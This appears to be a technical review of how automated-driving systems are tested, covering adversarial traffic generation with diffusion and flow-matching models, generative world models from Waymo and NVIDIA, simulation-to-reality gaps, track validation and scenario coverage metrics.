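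Chang and colleagues can also start from a rough hand-made path that leads to, say, a side impact. They add noise to the path and let the model remove it. The vehicle follows the hand-made path closely when they add little noise, and drives more like the recorded vehicles as they add more. This produced a much wider spread of contact points on the ego vehicle.

When STRIVE's rule-based planner drove the ego vehicle on nuScenes, Safe-Sim's attacker hit it in 43.2% of scenes and STRIVE's attacker hit it in 36.4%. Safe-Sim took about 105 seconds per scene, a quarter of STRIVE's time. In tests with other planners, Safe-Sim's attacker hit a learned planner that imitates recorded driving in 38.8% of scenes and PDM-Closed, the rule-based winner of a 2023 planning competition, in 26.9%. However, PDM-Closed also collided with vehicles that were not attacking it in 50.7% of scenes, so many of the crashes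 in these simulations are unrelated to the attack.

Later systems intervene more selectively. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) leaves a trained diffusion model unchanged and steers only a few chosen vehicles while the model removes noise.

### Flow matching

Search and guidance both push an ordinary traffic model towards a crash. A third approach trains a model on dangerous driving and learns how to get there from ordinary driving, using flow matching. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced the method for images. A network v gives a velocity for every point x and time t, and a sample moves according to

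dx/dt = v(x, t)

from t = 0, where it follows a starting distribution, to t = 1, where it should follow the data. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a starting point x₀, a data point x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Find the point on the straight line between them, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.
3. Ask the network for its velocity at x_t.
4. Adjust the network to reduce ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

The target x₁ − x₀ is the constant velocity needed to travel the line in one unit of time. (These formulas omit the tiny amount of noise that the original version leaves at the end.) Many lines with different velocities pass near the same point, but the network can return only one velocity there, and the average of those velocities minimizes the squared error. Lipman and colleagues proved that following this average velocity carries the starting distribution to the data distribution. They also showed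 that training on single pairs gives the same gradients, on average, as training on the unknown average field.

In this example, cyclists are dangerous only if they start on the left or the right, at −3 or 3, with equal probability. The model learns to move a sample x₀ from a standard Gaussian to one of these positions, x₁. For x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 3, the target velocity is 2, and the line from x₀ to x₁ reaches 1.5 at t = 0.25. For x₀ = 1 and x₁ = −3, the target velocity is −4. Both lines begin at 1, so the correct velocity there at t = 0 is the average of the two targets, −1.

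A program that starts at 1 and takes one full step lands at 1 − 1 = 0, in the harmless middle. If it takes two half steps instead, the first ends at 0.5. At that point and time, 99.8% of the probability belongs to lines that lead to 3, so the average velocity is 4.97. The second half step ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.97 = 2.99, almost exactly at the dangerous position. A sample that starts at 0.2 reaches only 1.6 in two steps, so it needs more steps.

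The straight training lines therefore don't guarantee straight paths, though *StocBench* (2026) notes that in practice the paths are straighter than a diffusion model's and need fewer steps. The starting distribution doesn't have to be noise. In rectified flow, a closely related method, it can be any distribution the user can sample, including ordinary traffic.

### From ordinary to dangerous traffic

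Gong, Zhang and colleagues at the automated-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto used this idea in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026). They first trained a variational autoencoder much like STRIVE's on both ordinary and dangerous driving, then froze it and trained a flow on dangerous clips only. For each clip, x₀ is a latent vector that is likely under the prior for that scene, and x₁ is the encoder's latent vector for the dangerous event that followed. When they trained both parts at once, the latent space kept changing while the flow was learning, and training became unstable.

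The flow has to be trained on examples of dangerous driving, so Gong and colleagues searched Waabi's driving logs and found about 500 clips with events such as abrupt cut-ins and hard braking. They held out 20% of them for testing. They also simulated about 10,000 dangerous clips in which a scripted car cuts in or brakes hard among traffic driven by a learned model.

The table gives their main results. A near miss is a scenario whose minimum time to collision (TTC) with the vehicle ahead is below three seconds. The collision figure is the average share of vehicles that collide. Lower values are better in the last three rows.

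| | Base model | Base model, dangerous clips only | STRIVE | Flow-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 22.9% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 45.8% |
| Vehicles that collide | 0.7% | 0.8% | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Distance from the recorded paths | 5.71 | 7.32 | 7.22 | 6.51 |
| Divergence from recorded accelerations | 0.101 | 0.136 | 0.151 | 0.131 |

The near-miss percentages correspond to 44 of 96 clips for Flow-VAE, 29 for STRIVE and 22 for the base model. If the counts were independent, Flow-VAE's lead over STRIVE would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The comparison also penalizes STRIVE for collisions, which it is designed to cause.

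Flow-VAE's median minimum TTC of 2.19 seconds also doesn't fit the definition. It would put at least half of the model's scenarios below three seconds, but the reported near-miss rate is 45.8%. The base model's median of 2.93 seconds conflicts with its near-miss rate in the same way. The medians and near-miss rates probably cover different sets of scenarios.

Much of the improvement comes from labeling each training clip by how dangerous it is. Gong and colleagues assign one of three danger levels based on TTC and vehicle motion, and a user can request a level. Without this label, the flow produced near misses in 31.9% of scenarios, about the same as STRIVE. The label helped only in combination with the flow. When they added it to the base model instead, the rate fell to 16.7%.

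A user can also control severity by stopping the flow early. The decoder produces ordinary driving at t = 0, dangerous driving at t = 1, and something milder than the full event in between. This works because the decoder also turns intermediate latent vectors into plausible traffic, whereas averaging two recorded paths directly could put a car between two lanes.

Simulated clips helped when Gong and colleagues mixed them with real ones.

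| Share of real clips in flow training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 39.5% | 39.6% | 45.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 35.4% |
| Vehicles that collide | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

There were too few real clips to use alone, and simulated clips were too crude without them. The 58.3% figure is probably a little optimistic because it is the best result from six mixtures evaluated on the same small test set. Every test scene also comes from a clip that actually became dangerous. It may be harder to start from an uneventful scene, as testers normally would.

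### One step instead of a hundred

A closed-loop simulator replans many times per scene, so extra network evaluations per plan slow it down. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates each plan in a single step with MeanFlow, a variant of flow matching. The network learns the average velocity over a sample's whole path instead of the velocity at one moment. In the cyclist example, the sample that starts at 1 should end at 3, so its average velocity is 2 and one step takes it to 3.

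RiskFlow generates accelerations and turning rates this way, then adjusts them in 30 guidance steps. The guidance moves a few selected vehicles towards other traffic and penalises leaving the road. RiskFlow averaged 48.6 seconds per scene on 100 nuScenes scenes, compared with 1.7 minutes for CTG, 3.8 for CCDiff and 18.2 for CTG++, all of which are diffusion-based. The diffusion-based methods evaluate their networks 100 times per plan, but RiskFlow is only twice as fast as CTG, presumably because guidance and simulation take up much of the remaining time.

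With five selected vehicles, RiskFlow scored 0.74 for realism, compared with 0.54 for CCDiff and 0.32 for STRIVE. RiskFlow and CCDiff both scored 0.55 for causing collisions, below STRIVE's 0.86. The collision score is scaled so that the lowest collision rate is 0 and the highest is 1. Those rates, inferred from the published figures, are about 34% and 56%, so STRIVE caused collisions in roughly seven more scenes per 100 than the other two.

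In the ablation with five selected vehicles, the full system had a collision in 46% of scenes. The figure was 44% without the guidance towards other traffic and 49% with no guidance at all, even though the model learned from collision-free recordings. These rates count crashes between any two vehicles, so most of the collisions probably come from errors in the traffic model and provide little information about a driving agent.

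The one-step training may also reduce variety. MeanFlow has to correct for the difference between the velocity at one moment and the average velocity. That correction is 3 in the cyclist example, but Li, Lan and colleagues limit it to 0.03 in the network's scaled units to keep training stable. A network that minimised the resulting loss perfectly would return something close to the average of all plausible futures, whatever noise it started from. This average would score well on realism because it is smooth and never far from the recorded future. Li, Lan and colleagues report no measure of variety that could rule this out.

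### Forcing a particular collision

*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) imposes the collision as a constraint while a flow-matching model generates the attacker's actions, whereas guidance only makes a collision more likely. A selector first picks the attacker and one of four collision types (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on). The constraints then specify which parts of the vehicles should touch, at what angle, and at what minimum closing speed, such as 7 m/s for a head-on crash.

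After each step of the flow, the program predicts where the attacker and the ego vehicle will be at the planned moment of impact. It then makes roughly the smallest change to the attacker's actions that satisfies the constraints. Early in the flow, it blends the corrected actions with the original noise, so the constraints take full effect only at the end.

The planned impact is always 5 to 10 time steps (0.5 to 1 second) ahead, so the corrections can be abrupt. If the attacker would otherwise be 3 m short of contact after one second, it needs an extra acceleration of 6 m/s².

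With STRIVE's rule-based planner, CCFM caused a collision in 46.4% of eight-second nuScenes scenes, compared with 25.8% for Safe-Sim and 20.8% for STRIVE. On nuPlan, a larger set of recordings, the rates were 83.1% for CCFM and 42.1% for Safe-Sim. CCFM's rates are below 100% because the constraints hold only for the ego path that the program predicted, and the ego vehicle can still brake or swerve.

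Li, Liang and colleagues also tried guiding their own flow model with a Safe-Sim-style cost. This raised the collision rate from 8.2% to 10.2%, while the constraints raised it to 46.4%. The comparison understates how well guidance can work, since Safe-Sim itself reached 25.8% in the same simulator.

The collision matched the selected type in 84.3% of cases when the selector chose a type that suited the scene. When the researchers requested the same type in every scene, the match was 70.7% for rear-end crashes, 16.4% for head-on, 14.5% for side and 4.6% for cut-ins, so a tester can't rely on a request to produce cut-ins. *CrashDiffuser* (2026), which uses diffusion, similarly found that changing the requested side of impact was harder when the target vehicle reacted to the attacker.

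### What the realism scores measure

These studies use three main kinds of realism score. The off-road rate counts vehicles, or moments, outside the drivable area. Displacement error is the average distance between a generated path and the recorded one. The third kind compares histograms of acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) with those of human drivers, often using the Wasserstein distance (how far probability would have to move for the histograms to match).

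Displacement error penalises any departure from the recording, including the departure needed to turn an uneventful recording into a near miss. The histograms ignore context, so they count hard braking at a red light the same as hard braking for no reason on a motorway.

Averaging over all vehicles can also hide an attacker's strange behavior. When Chang and colleagues removed the terms that keep vehicles on their routes and away from each other, the attacker left the road in 23.1% of cases, up from 13.8%, but their histogram score stayed at 0.58. In CCFM's test, the average displacement was 5.9 m over all generated paths but 12.0 m for the attacker. A tester should therefore ask for the attacker's scores separately.

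Collision rates vary between studies too. All the figures below come from nuScenes scenes with the same type of rule-based planner.

| Method | Rempe and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Li, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 27.4% | 36.4% | 20.8% |
| Safe-Sim | not tested | 43.2% | 25.8% |

Differences in scene selection and simulator settings change scores as much as a new method does, so comparisons are useful mainly within a single study.

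### Is adversarial traffic a fair test?

Gong and colleagues object that real drivers don't try to hit anyone, so a system that attacks the ego vehicle produces unnatural behaviour and neglects the near misses that drivers face. The attackers are also given information that no driver has. CCFM, for example, gives its attacker the ego vehicle's planned path, so the attacker can aim for where the ego vehicle will soon be.

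The case for adversarial traffic is that a fault in the planner is real whatever the other driver's motive. STRIVE's most common crash was head-on, partly because the rule-based planner could not change lanes. Rempe and colleagues found that flaw because so many collisions were of the same type. They also used the scenarios to tune the planner, which cut its collision rate in difficult scenes from 68.6% to 51.4% but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding separate settings for dangerous moments brought the rate in ordinary scenes back to 4.6%, while the rate in difficult scenes was 54.3%.

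Whether the planner could have avoided the crash matters more than whether the attacker looks natural. Rempe and colleagues found that crashes from behind were the hardest to avoid. Half of CCFM's collisions hit the rear of the ego vehicle, compared with 18% of STRIVE's in the same test. Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Some must be avoidable, because the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 51.6% of their scenes and PDM-Closed in only 36.1%. STRIVE's check for an avoiding path is useful but lenient, because the optimiser can use the attacker's future movements. Comparing the planner with a baseline driver, as differential adaptive stress testing does, would be stricter.

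Flow-VAE can only reproduce the kinds of danger in its training clips, mainly cut-ins and hard braking, and it doesn't search for a particular agent's weaknesses. It generates the ego vehicle's motion along with everyone else's, so its tests can't show whether a driving agent would fail in the near misses it produces. It also can't estimate how often near misses occur, because Gong and colleagues picked the dangerous clips deliberately and the user chooses the severity. For finding faults, adversarial traffic with a strict avoidability check is the better-supported choice so far.

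## Can generated worlds stand in for the road?

Learned traffic models produce a position and a speed for every vehicle. That is enough to test a planner that takes these values as input, but an agent that drives from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) must first detect the vehicles, such as a car cutting in, in its sensor data. It can fail at that step, as OpenPilot did when simulated sunlight blinded its camera. A closed-loop test of such an agent needs new sensor data after every action.

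### Replay, reconstruction and generation

If the agent steers a metre to the left of the human driver's path, recorded footage still shows the road from the old position. Reconstruction software can render the view from the new position by fitting a three-dimensional model to the recorded images, often as a cloud of small translucent blobs (Gaussian splatting). The model contains only what the cameras recorded, so the picture blurs or loses pieces as the car leaves the original route.

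A world model generates the view instead. Rahmani and colleagues write it as a probability distribution,

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ, c),

where o is the sensor data at each time step, a is the ego vehicle's action and c is any other input, such as a map or a text description. The simulator draws the next frame from this distribution, passes it to the agent, receives an action and repeats. The network can fill in a side street that no camera recorded, because it has learned from other footage what side streets look like. The result is a plausible street, but not necessarily the one that is there.

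The network may also fail to learn the dependence on the action a. In ordinary recordings, the next second mostly continues the last one, so a model can predict well while ignoring the controls. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) recommends testing for this by changing the action and checking whether the prediction changes. In the cut-in with a 20 m gap and a closing speed of 8 m/s, the gap after one second should be 12 m if the agent does nothing and about 14 m if it brakes at 3.9 m/s², so the car ahead should look roughly 15% wider in the video without braking. If it looks the same in both videos, the model is ignoring the brakes, and a crash in the braking video is not evidence against the agent.

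### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data for the company's own sensors as well as camera images.

Engineers can control a simulation through driving actions, scene layout or text. Changing the driving action lets them test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. The layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and what other road users do. Text can change the weather or the time of day, or create a whole scene, such as a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road. A more efficient version of the model that generates the simulation runs longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane.

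The model can also convert dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this the most realistic and factual option because it starts from real video. That is fair for the camera images, but an ordinary camera doesn't record distances, so the model has to infer the lidar data, usually with no laser measurement of the scene to check it against.

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The published videos show that the model can generate a tornado, but not how often its lidar output is wrong or whether an agent that crashes in a generated scene would crash in a real one.

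### NVIDIA's OmniDreams

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (June 2026) gives a much fuller account of NVIDIA's own system, a video model with two billion parameters trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. A separate simulator, AlpaSim, usually sets where everything goes. It moves the vehicles and draws a sketch of the scene, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. OmniDreams turns the sketch into realistic camera images, guided by a text prompt, a first image and its memory of recent frames. It doesn't produce lidar data.

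The main test compared OmniDreams with NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction simulator. Four driving agents drove 501 scenes of 20 seconds in each, and their ranking by total incidents (collisions and road departures) was the same in both. NVIDIA overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. Two rankings of four agents would match by chance one time in 24. The fourth agent was built from OmniDreams, and the other three were all Alpamayo 1.5, using four, two or one of its cameras, so any simulator in which extra cameras help would rank those three the same way.

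The reference was also another simulator, NuRec, which NVIDIA argues is close to reality near the recorded route. NVIDIA counted incidents only when the ego vehicle was within 4 m of that route, where a tester least needs a generator.

Further from the route, the generated video held up much better than the reconstruction on Fréchet video distance, which measures how far the statistics of a set of videos differ from those of real footage. A low distance means that the images resemble driving videos in general, but they may still differ from what a camera at that spot would have recorded. Quality also declined over time in a separate test, where the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five.

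Timing is a more practical limitation. The four-camera version generates video in blocks of 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds, and AlpaSim commits the ego vehicle and the other traffic to their planned paths for each block. If a pedestrian steps out just after a block begins, the agent can't respond until the next one. At 12 m/s, the car covers 6.4 m in that time. In the junction example, a tenth of a second of extra detection delay separated a safe stop from a collision, so some crashes in these runs could come from the block length alone.

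Generated video is also a slow way to estimate rare failures. The one-camera version produces 68 frames per second on one of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, so a 20-second run at 30 frames per second takes about nine seconds. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with 10% error by direct sampling takes 10⁸ runs, or about 28 years on one processor, not counting the driving agent's own computation.

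### Wayve and the newest systems

The British company Wayve has developed similar models. Its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) presents a model that generates multi-camera video, with control over the ego vehicle's motion, other road users, the environment and the road. Its successor, GAIA-3, was released in December 2025 and is meant for evaluating driving agents as well as generating video. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claims that simulated tests with GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. Outsiders can't judge either claim without the underlying counts. According to EVMagz, Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to find out whether such models are good enough for formal safety evaluation.

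Several more appeared in November 2026. Joshi (2026), in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, introduced new versions of the model family from which NVIDIA developed OmniDreams. Dobler (2026), in *BirdDreams*, reported on a world model from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST in which other traffic reacts to the ego vehicle's manoeuvres. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) argues that good images alone don't prove a model has learned what matters for driving. Its developers connected a planner to the model's internal representation and scored the planner on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. A good score is evidence that the model represents the road and the traffic well, but it doesn't show whether the model's images would make a fair test for someone else's agent.

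### Tracing a simulated crash

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality. It distinguishes false alarms, in which the agent fails only in the simulator, from false confidence, in which it fails only on the road. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can put a dangerous car on the street.

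Suppose the agent hits the other car in a generated cut-in. The fault may lie in any of four places.

| Source of the error | What might have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Driving agent | It detected the car in time but braked late | Supply exact positions in place of its own detections and see whether it still crashes |
| Sensor model | A reflection that no real camera would record hid the car | Run the agent's detector on real and simulated images of the same scene |
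| Traffic behaviour | The other car held a recorded path that any driver would have abandoned | Replace the recording with a driver model that reacts |
| Generator | The car vanished for a few frames or ignored the ego vehicle's braking | Compare the images with the simulator's positions, and repeat with a new random seed |

The first check needs an agent with separate modules. An end-to-end agent has no list of detections to replace, so Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest altering the simulated input in controlled ways and observing how the agent's driving changes. The last check needs a simulator that records positions separately from the images, as AlpaSim does. If a single network generates the layout, motion and images together, there is no separate record to compare the images with.

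OmniDreams can have this problem with unusual objects. When NVIDIA pasted an object into the first image without adding a box to the sketch, the video often contained visual errors. A later version, trained with some boxes missing, generates plausible motion for objects without boxes. But if AlpaSim has no box for an animal, it presumably has no position to use when checking for a collision.

Errors in simulated traffic can be as misleading as errors in the images. When NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 1.5 on a larger set of 574 scenes, the collision rate was 6.9%, of which rear collisions made up 5.3 percentage points. Other vehicles in this setup can follow recorded paths regardless of what the tested car does, so some of those rear collisions may be false alarms.

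Even the agent may differ between the simulator and the road. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reported that a network can behave differently after they compress it to run on a vehicle's computer. They also judge a simulator's realism by what they are using it to test, since one that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

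Research so far gives little idea of which errors matter most. Of the 235 studies, 84 dealt only with perception and 15 only with the behaviour of other traffic. Eighty-nine tested no driving function, so they can measure a difference between simulation and reality but not whether it would change the result of a test.

### From the simulator to the test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated failures with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and wrote a scenario in Scenic in which the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the pause lasted.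 They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team picked seven cases and repeated them on the track in a total of 23 runs, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 | 3 |
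| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (3 cases) | 1 | 9 |
| Clearly safe (2 cases) | 0 | 5 |

The simulator had some predictive value. If it had none, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling in the first row would have been about 0.9%, treating the runs as independent. But that row has only eight runs, so the true share of failures that carry over could be anywhere from 24% to 91%.

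Simulation and track tests can also give the same result for different reasons. Two track runs of the same test case were unsafe for unrelated reasons. In one, which ended in the study's only collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other, the planner was at fault. In most of the unsafe runs, it switched between yielding and going ahead. Fremont and colleagues diagnosed the track runs but not the simulated ones, so nobody knows which of these faults occurred in simulation.

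The table provides even less evidence about failures the simulator missed. In 1,000 scenarios like these, about 20 would fail in simulation, and 12 or 13 of those would also fail on the track. If 2% of the other 980 failed on the track, they would add about 20 failures, and most track failures would come from scenarios that had passed in simulation. Five safe runs can't rule that out, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

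Some of the mismatch came from the track, where a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. The team therefore measured the actual timing and simulated four of the track runs again, five times each. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modelled a slight slope badly. The repeats also differed from one another, because Apollo doesn't always respond the same way to the same situation. On the track, the minimum distance in one test case ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. A tester should repeat both the simulation and the track run before concluding that they disagree.

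Later evidence is limited. The closed-road test of ScenGE used only two scenarios, both chosen as dangerous, so it can't show what simulation misses. In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues were still calling for a benchmark of paired simulated and physical runs that reports every combination of pass and fail.

Labor is one reason for the shortage. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for a full day to set up and complete around 25 runs. Track tests can confirm particular failures, but validating a very low failure rate takes too many runs to be practical. Suppose a simulator puts the failure probability at 1 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer failures than it finds, a tester would need about 300,000 track runs without a failure, drawn from scenarios that passed in simulation. At 25 runs a day, that would take 33 years.

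### Measuring the gap in the sensor data

Sensor data are easier to compare, because one drive yields thousands of images. Conventional simulators reproduce these data imperfectly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that CARLA calculates lidar data by tracing rays to the surfaces in a scene, which leaves out many details of real laser returns. Simulators also often ignore delays, drift in motion sensors, and GPS signals that bounce off buildings.

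*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated and real camera images using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. The simulated images scored 0.21. Images from mixed reality, in which a physical vehicle uses its real sensors and software adds virtual obstacles, scored 0.93, and the lidar error was over 60% lower than in pure simulation. Much of that gain is automatic because most of a mixed-reality image is real. The position of the virtual obstacles is a stricter test. At 40 cm, their overlap with real obstacles was 0.81 for one obstacle and 0.75 for two, where 1 is a perfect match.

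Image quality can change without much effect on what the agent detects. When NVIDIA switched OmniDreams to a faster image decoder, the Fréchet distance nearly doubled, from 24.8 to 45.4, but the score of a standard vehicle detector on the same videos fell only from 0.400 to 0.376. A small visual change can also hide a pedestrian the agent needs to react to. Testers should therefore compare detections and driving decisions as well as images.

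Paired data can also make an imperfect simulator useful. *Sim2Val* (2025) took real drives and neural reconstructions of them, with the same driving policy in both, and used the simulator to sharpen estimates of real performance:

estimate = R̄ − β(S̄ₙ − S̄ₖ).

Here R̄ is the average result of n real drives, S̄ₙ is the simulated average for the same drives, S̄ₖ is the average of k further simulations, and β is a weight the tester fits. If the n drives were easier in simulation than the k others, they were probably easier in reality too, and the formula corrects for that. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because an error such as making every gap 1 m too short appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

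The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. The variance falls by a share of ρ²k/(n + k), which is 84% for ρ = 0.995, n = 138 and k = 781. The measured reduction was up to 82.9%, so 138 real drives gave as precise an estimate as 807 would have without the simulator. The results compared were the distance to the closest vehicle and the average deviation from the centre of the lane, in drives that a simulator can follow closely. The correlation may be much lower in a near miss, where a small difference in timing changes the outcome. The method also needs real drives to pair with simulated ones, and nobody has real drives for the tornado.

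### Situations the fleet never met

Rare events like the tornado are nevertheless the best argument for world models. Replay and reconstruction start from a car's recordings, and a hand-built simulator contains only what someone has modelled. A world model trained on general video can produce a lion, a burning street or furniture sliding off a roof rack in minutes. If the agent drives straight at the lion, engineers have found behaviour worth checking, even if the lion looks unrealistic. They can then test the same reaction with a dummy on a track.

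Errors in physics are a more serious problem than unrealistic fur. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University, warn that generated scenes can look flawless while breaking physical laws. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Using one program for the images and another for the car's motion, as OmniDreams and AlpaSim do, helps only if the tester keeps the two consistent. A prompt for snow changes only the images. At 12 m/s, a car needs about 8 m to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.9 and about 37 m with 0.2. If the tester changes the prompt but not the friction, the agent can pass a snow test in which the car still brakes as it would on dry asphalt.

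Zhang, Wald and colleagues also object to using one world model for both training and testing. If the model understates how much cars skid in rain, an agent trained in it will learn to drive too fast and will score well for it in testing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company's driver, simulator and evaluation system all build on one foundation model, which makes shared errors of this kind possible. Waymo uses real driving as a safeguard and states that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when driving fully autonomously.

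The probability of encountering a generated scene on the road is unknown. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says a driving model should spread its probability over the futures that could really follow, and a well-trained model might do so for the next few seconds of ordinary traffic. But those probabilities don't show how often the scene itself occurs. NVIDIA gave rare weather, roadworks and vulnerable road users extra weight in OmniDreams' training data, so even the model's own frequencies differ from those on the road. Without knowing how likely each scene is on the road, a tester can't compute importance-sampling weights to correct for the difference.

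A tester who needs a failure rate should set the probability of each situation outside the world model. The tester can sample the road, weather, traffic and starting states from layered distributions, simulate the vehicles' motion with a physics program, and use the world model only to generate the sensor data at each moment. The estimate then depends on a narrower assumption, that the agent responds to generated images as it would to real ones, which paired real and generated drives can test in ordinary conditions. Scenes made from a text prompt are useful for finding faults but shouldn't count towards the rate.

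## How is coverage of the scenario space judged?

A world model can generate scenes indefinitely, so a tester needs a way to judge what those scenes have exercised. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions or behaviours that the tests have exercised. The set is complete if it includes every relevant condition or behaviour. If a tester runs the cut-in with every combination of short and long gaps, low and high speeds, and wet and dry roads, coverage of those conditions is 100%, but the set is incomplete because it leaves out low sun.

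Miles, runs and failures are easy to count, but the counts don't measure coverage. Ten thousand runs may repeat one easy cut-in on a dry road, and an absence of failures may only mean that the tests were easy. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, repeat an argument by Alexander and colleagues that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Miles and runs have no upper limit, and nobody knows the total number of failures, so a tester can't turn any of these counts into a percentage.

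### Bins and pairs of bins

The simplest coverage measure divides each parameter's range into bins and counts the bins that contain at least one run. Suppose the tester uses four bins each for the cut-in's gap, relative speed, cut-in time and friction. Four well-chosen runs can fill all 16 bins, but each friction bin then occurs with only one gap bin, so the tester may have tried ice with a long gap and never with a short one.

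Pairwise coverage counts combinations of bins from two parameters. The same idea extends to three or more.

| What the tester counts | Combinations to fill | Fewest runs that can fill them |
|---|---|---|
| Single bins | 16 | 4 |
| Pairs of bins | 96 | 16 |
| Groups of three bins | 256 | 64 |
| All four parameters together | 256 | 256 |

The 16 runs that fill every pair contain only a quarter of the three-way combinations. If the agent fails only on ice, with a short gap and a fast lane change, a tester with full pairwise coverage has a one-in-four chance of having tried that combination. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) states that most coverage arguments consider one factor at a time, or at most two or three together. The junction collision in the layered sampling example depended on five factors: rain, a waiting car, a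 pedestrian, a short gap and a slow detection.

A filled bin is also weak evidence about the other values in that bin. In the earlier braking example, the ego vehicle crashes at a friction coefficient of 0.2, but at 0.29 it would just avoid the collision. If the lowest bin runs from 0.1 to 0.3, a passing run at 0.29 fills it, and the tester may never try 0.2. Narrower bins reduce this problem but multiply the number of combinations.

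Filling bins also requires different runs from estimating a failure rate. If ice and very short gaps each occur independently in 1% of cut-ins, they occur together on average once in 10,000 draws from the nominal distribution. A tester who wants to fill that bin should set both values directly, then weight the result by the pair's probability.

### Tags and scenario categories

Bins suit a single logical scenario. To compare many kinds of scenario, de Gelder and colleagues sort them into categories, such as cut-ins, and attach tags for relevant conditions, such as rain. Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L, and let n be the number of examples that the tester wants of each combination. The tag-based coverage is

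coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every combination of tag and category. Take two tags, two categories and a target of 10.

| | Cut-in | Car ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 12 | 10 |
| Darkness | 4 | 0 |

The formula caps the 12 at 10, so the sum is 10 + 10 + 4 + 0 = 24. The target is 40, so coverage is 60%. Another thousand cut-ins in rain would not change this, but ten examples of a car braking in darkness would raise it to 85%.

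De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle, and their software extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The 18 tags described the type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles.

Tag coverage was 100% with a target of 10 examples per combination. With a target of 100, the published counts give 96.6%, because nine of the 180 combinations have fewer than 100 examples. Eight of those nine come from the two categories in which the ego vehicle changes lane, and they involve another vehicle that is alongside or also changing lane. A tester looking for side collisions would want these cases most, so the list of unfilled combinations is more useful than the percentage.

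None of the 18 tags describes weather, light or road layout, so the full score doesn't show whether the scenarios cover motorway driving in rain. De Gelder and colleagues recommend taking tags from the ODD description. Some combinations of those tags may be impossible or nearly impossible, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, and the tester has to remove them from the target or accept a score below 100%.

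Another measure of coverage is the share of the recordings that the scenarios describe. Only about 75% of time instants belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything covered by the ten scenario categories. Adding a category for driving without a vehicle ahead would bring the figure to 100%.

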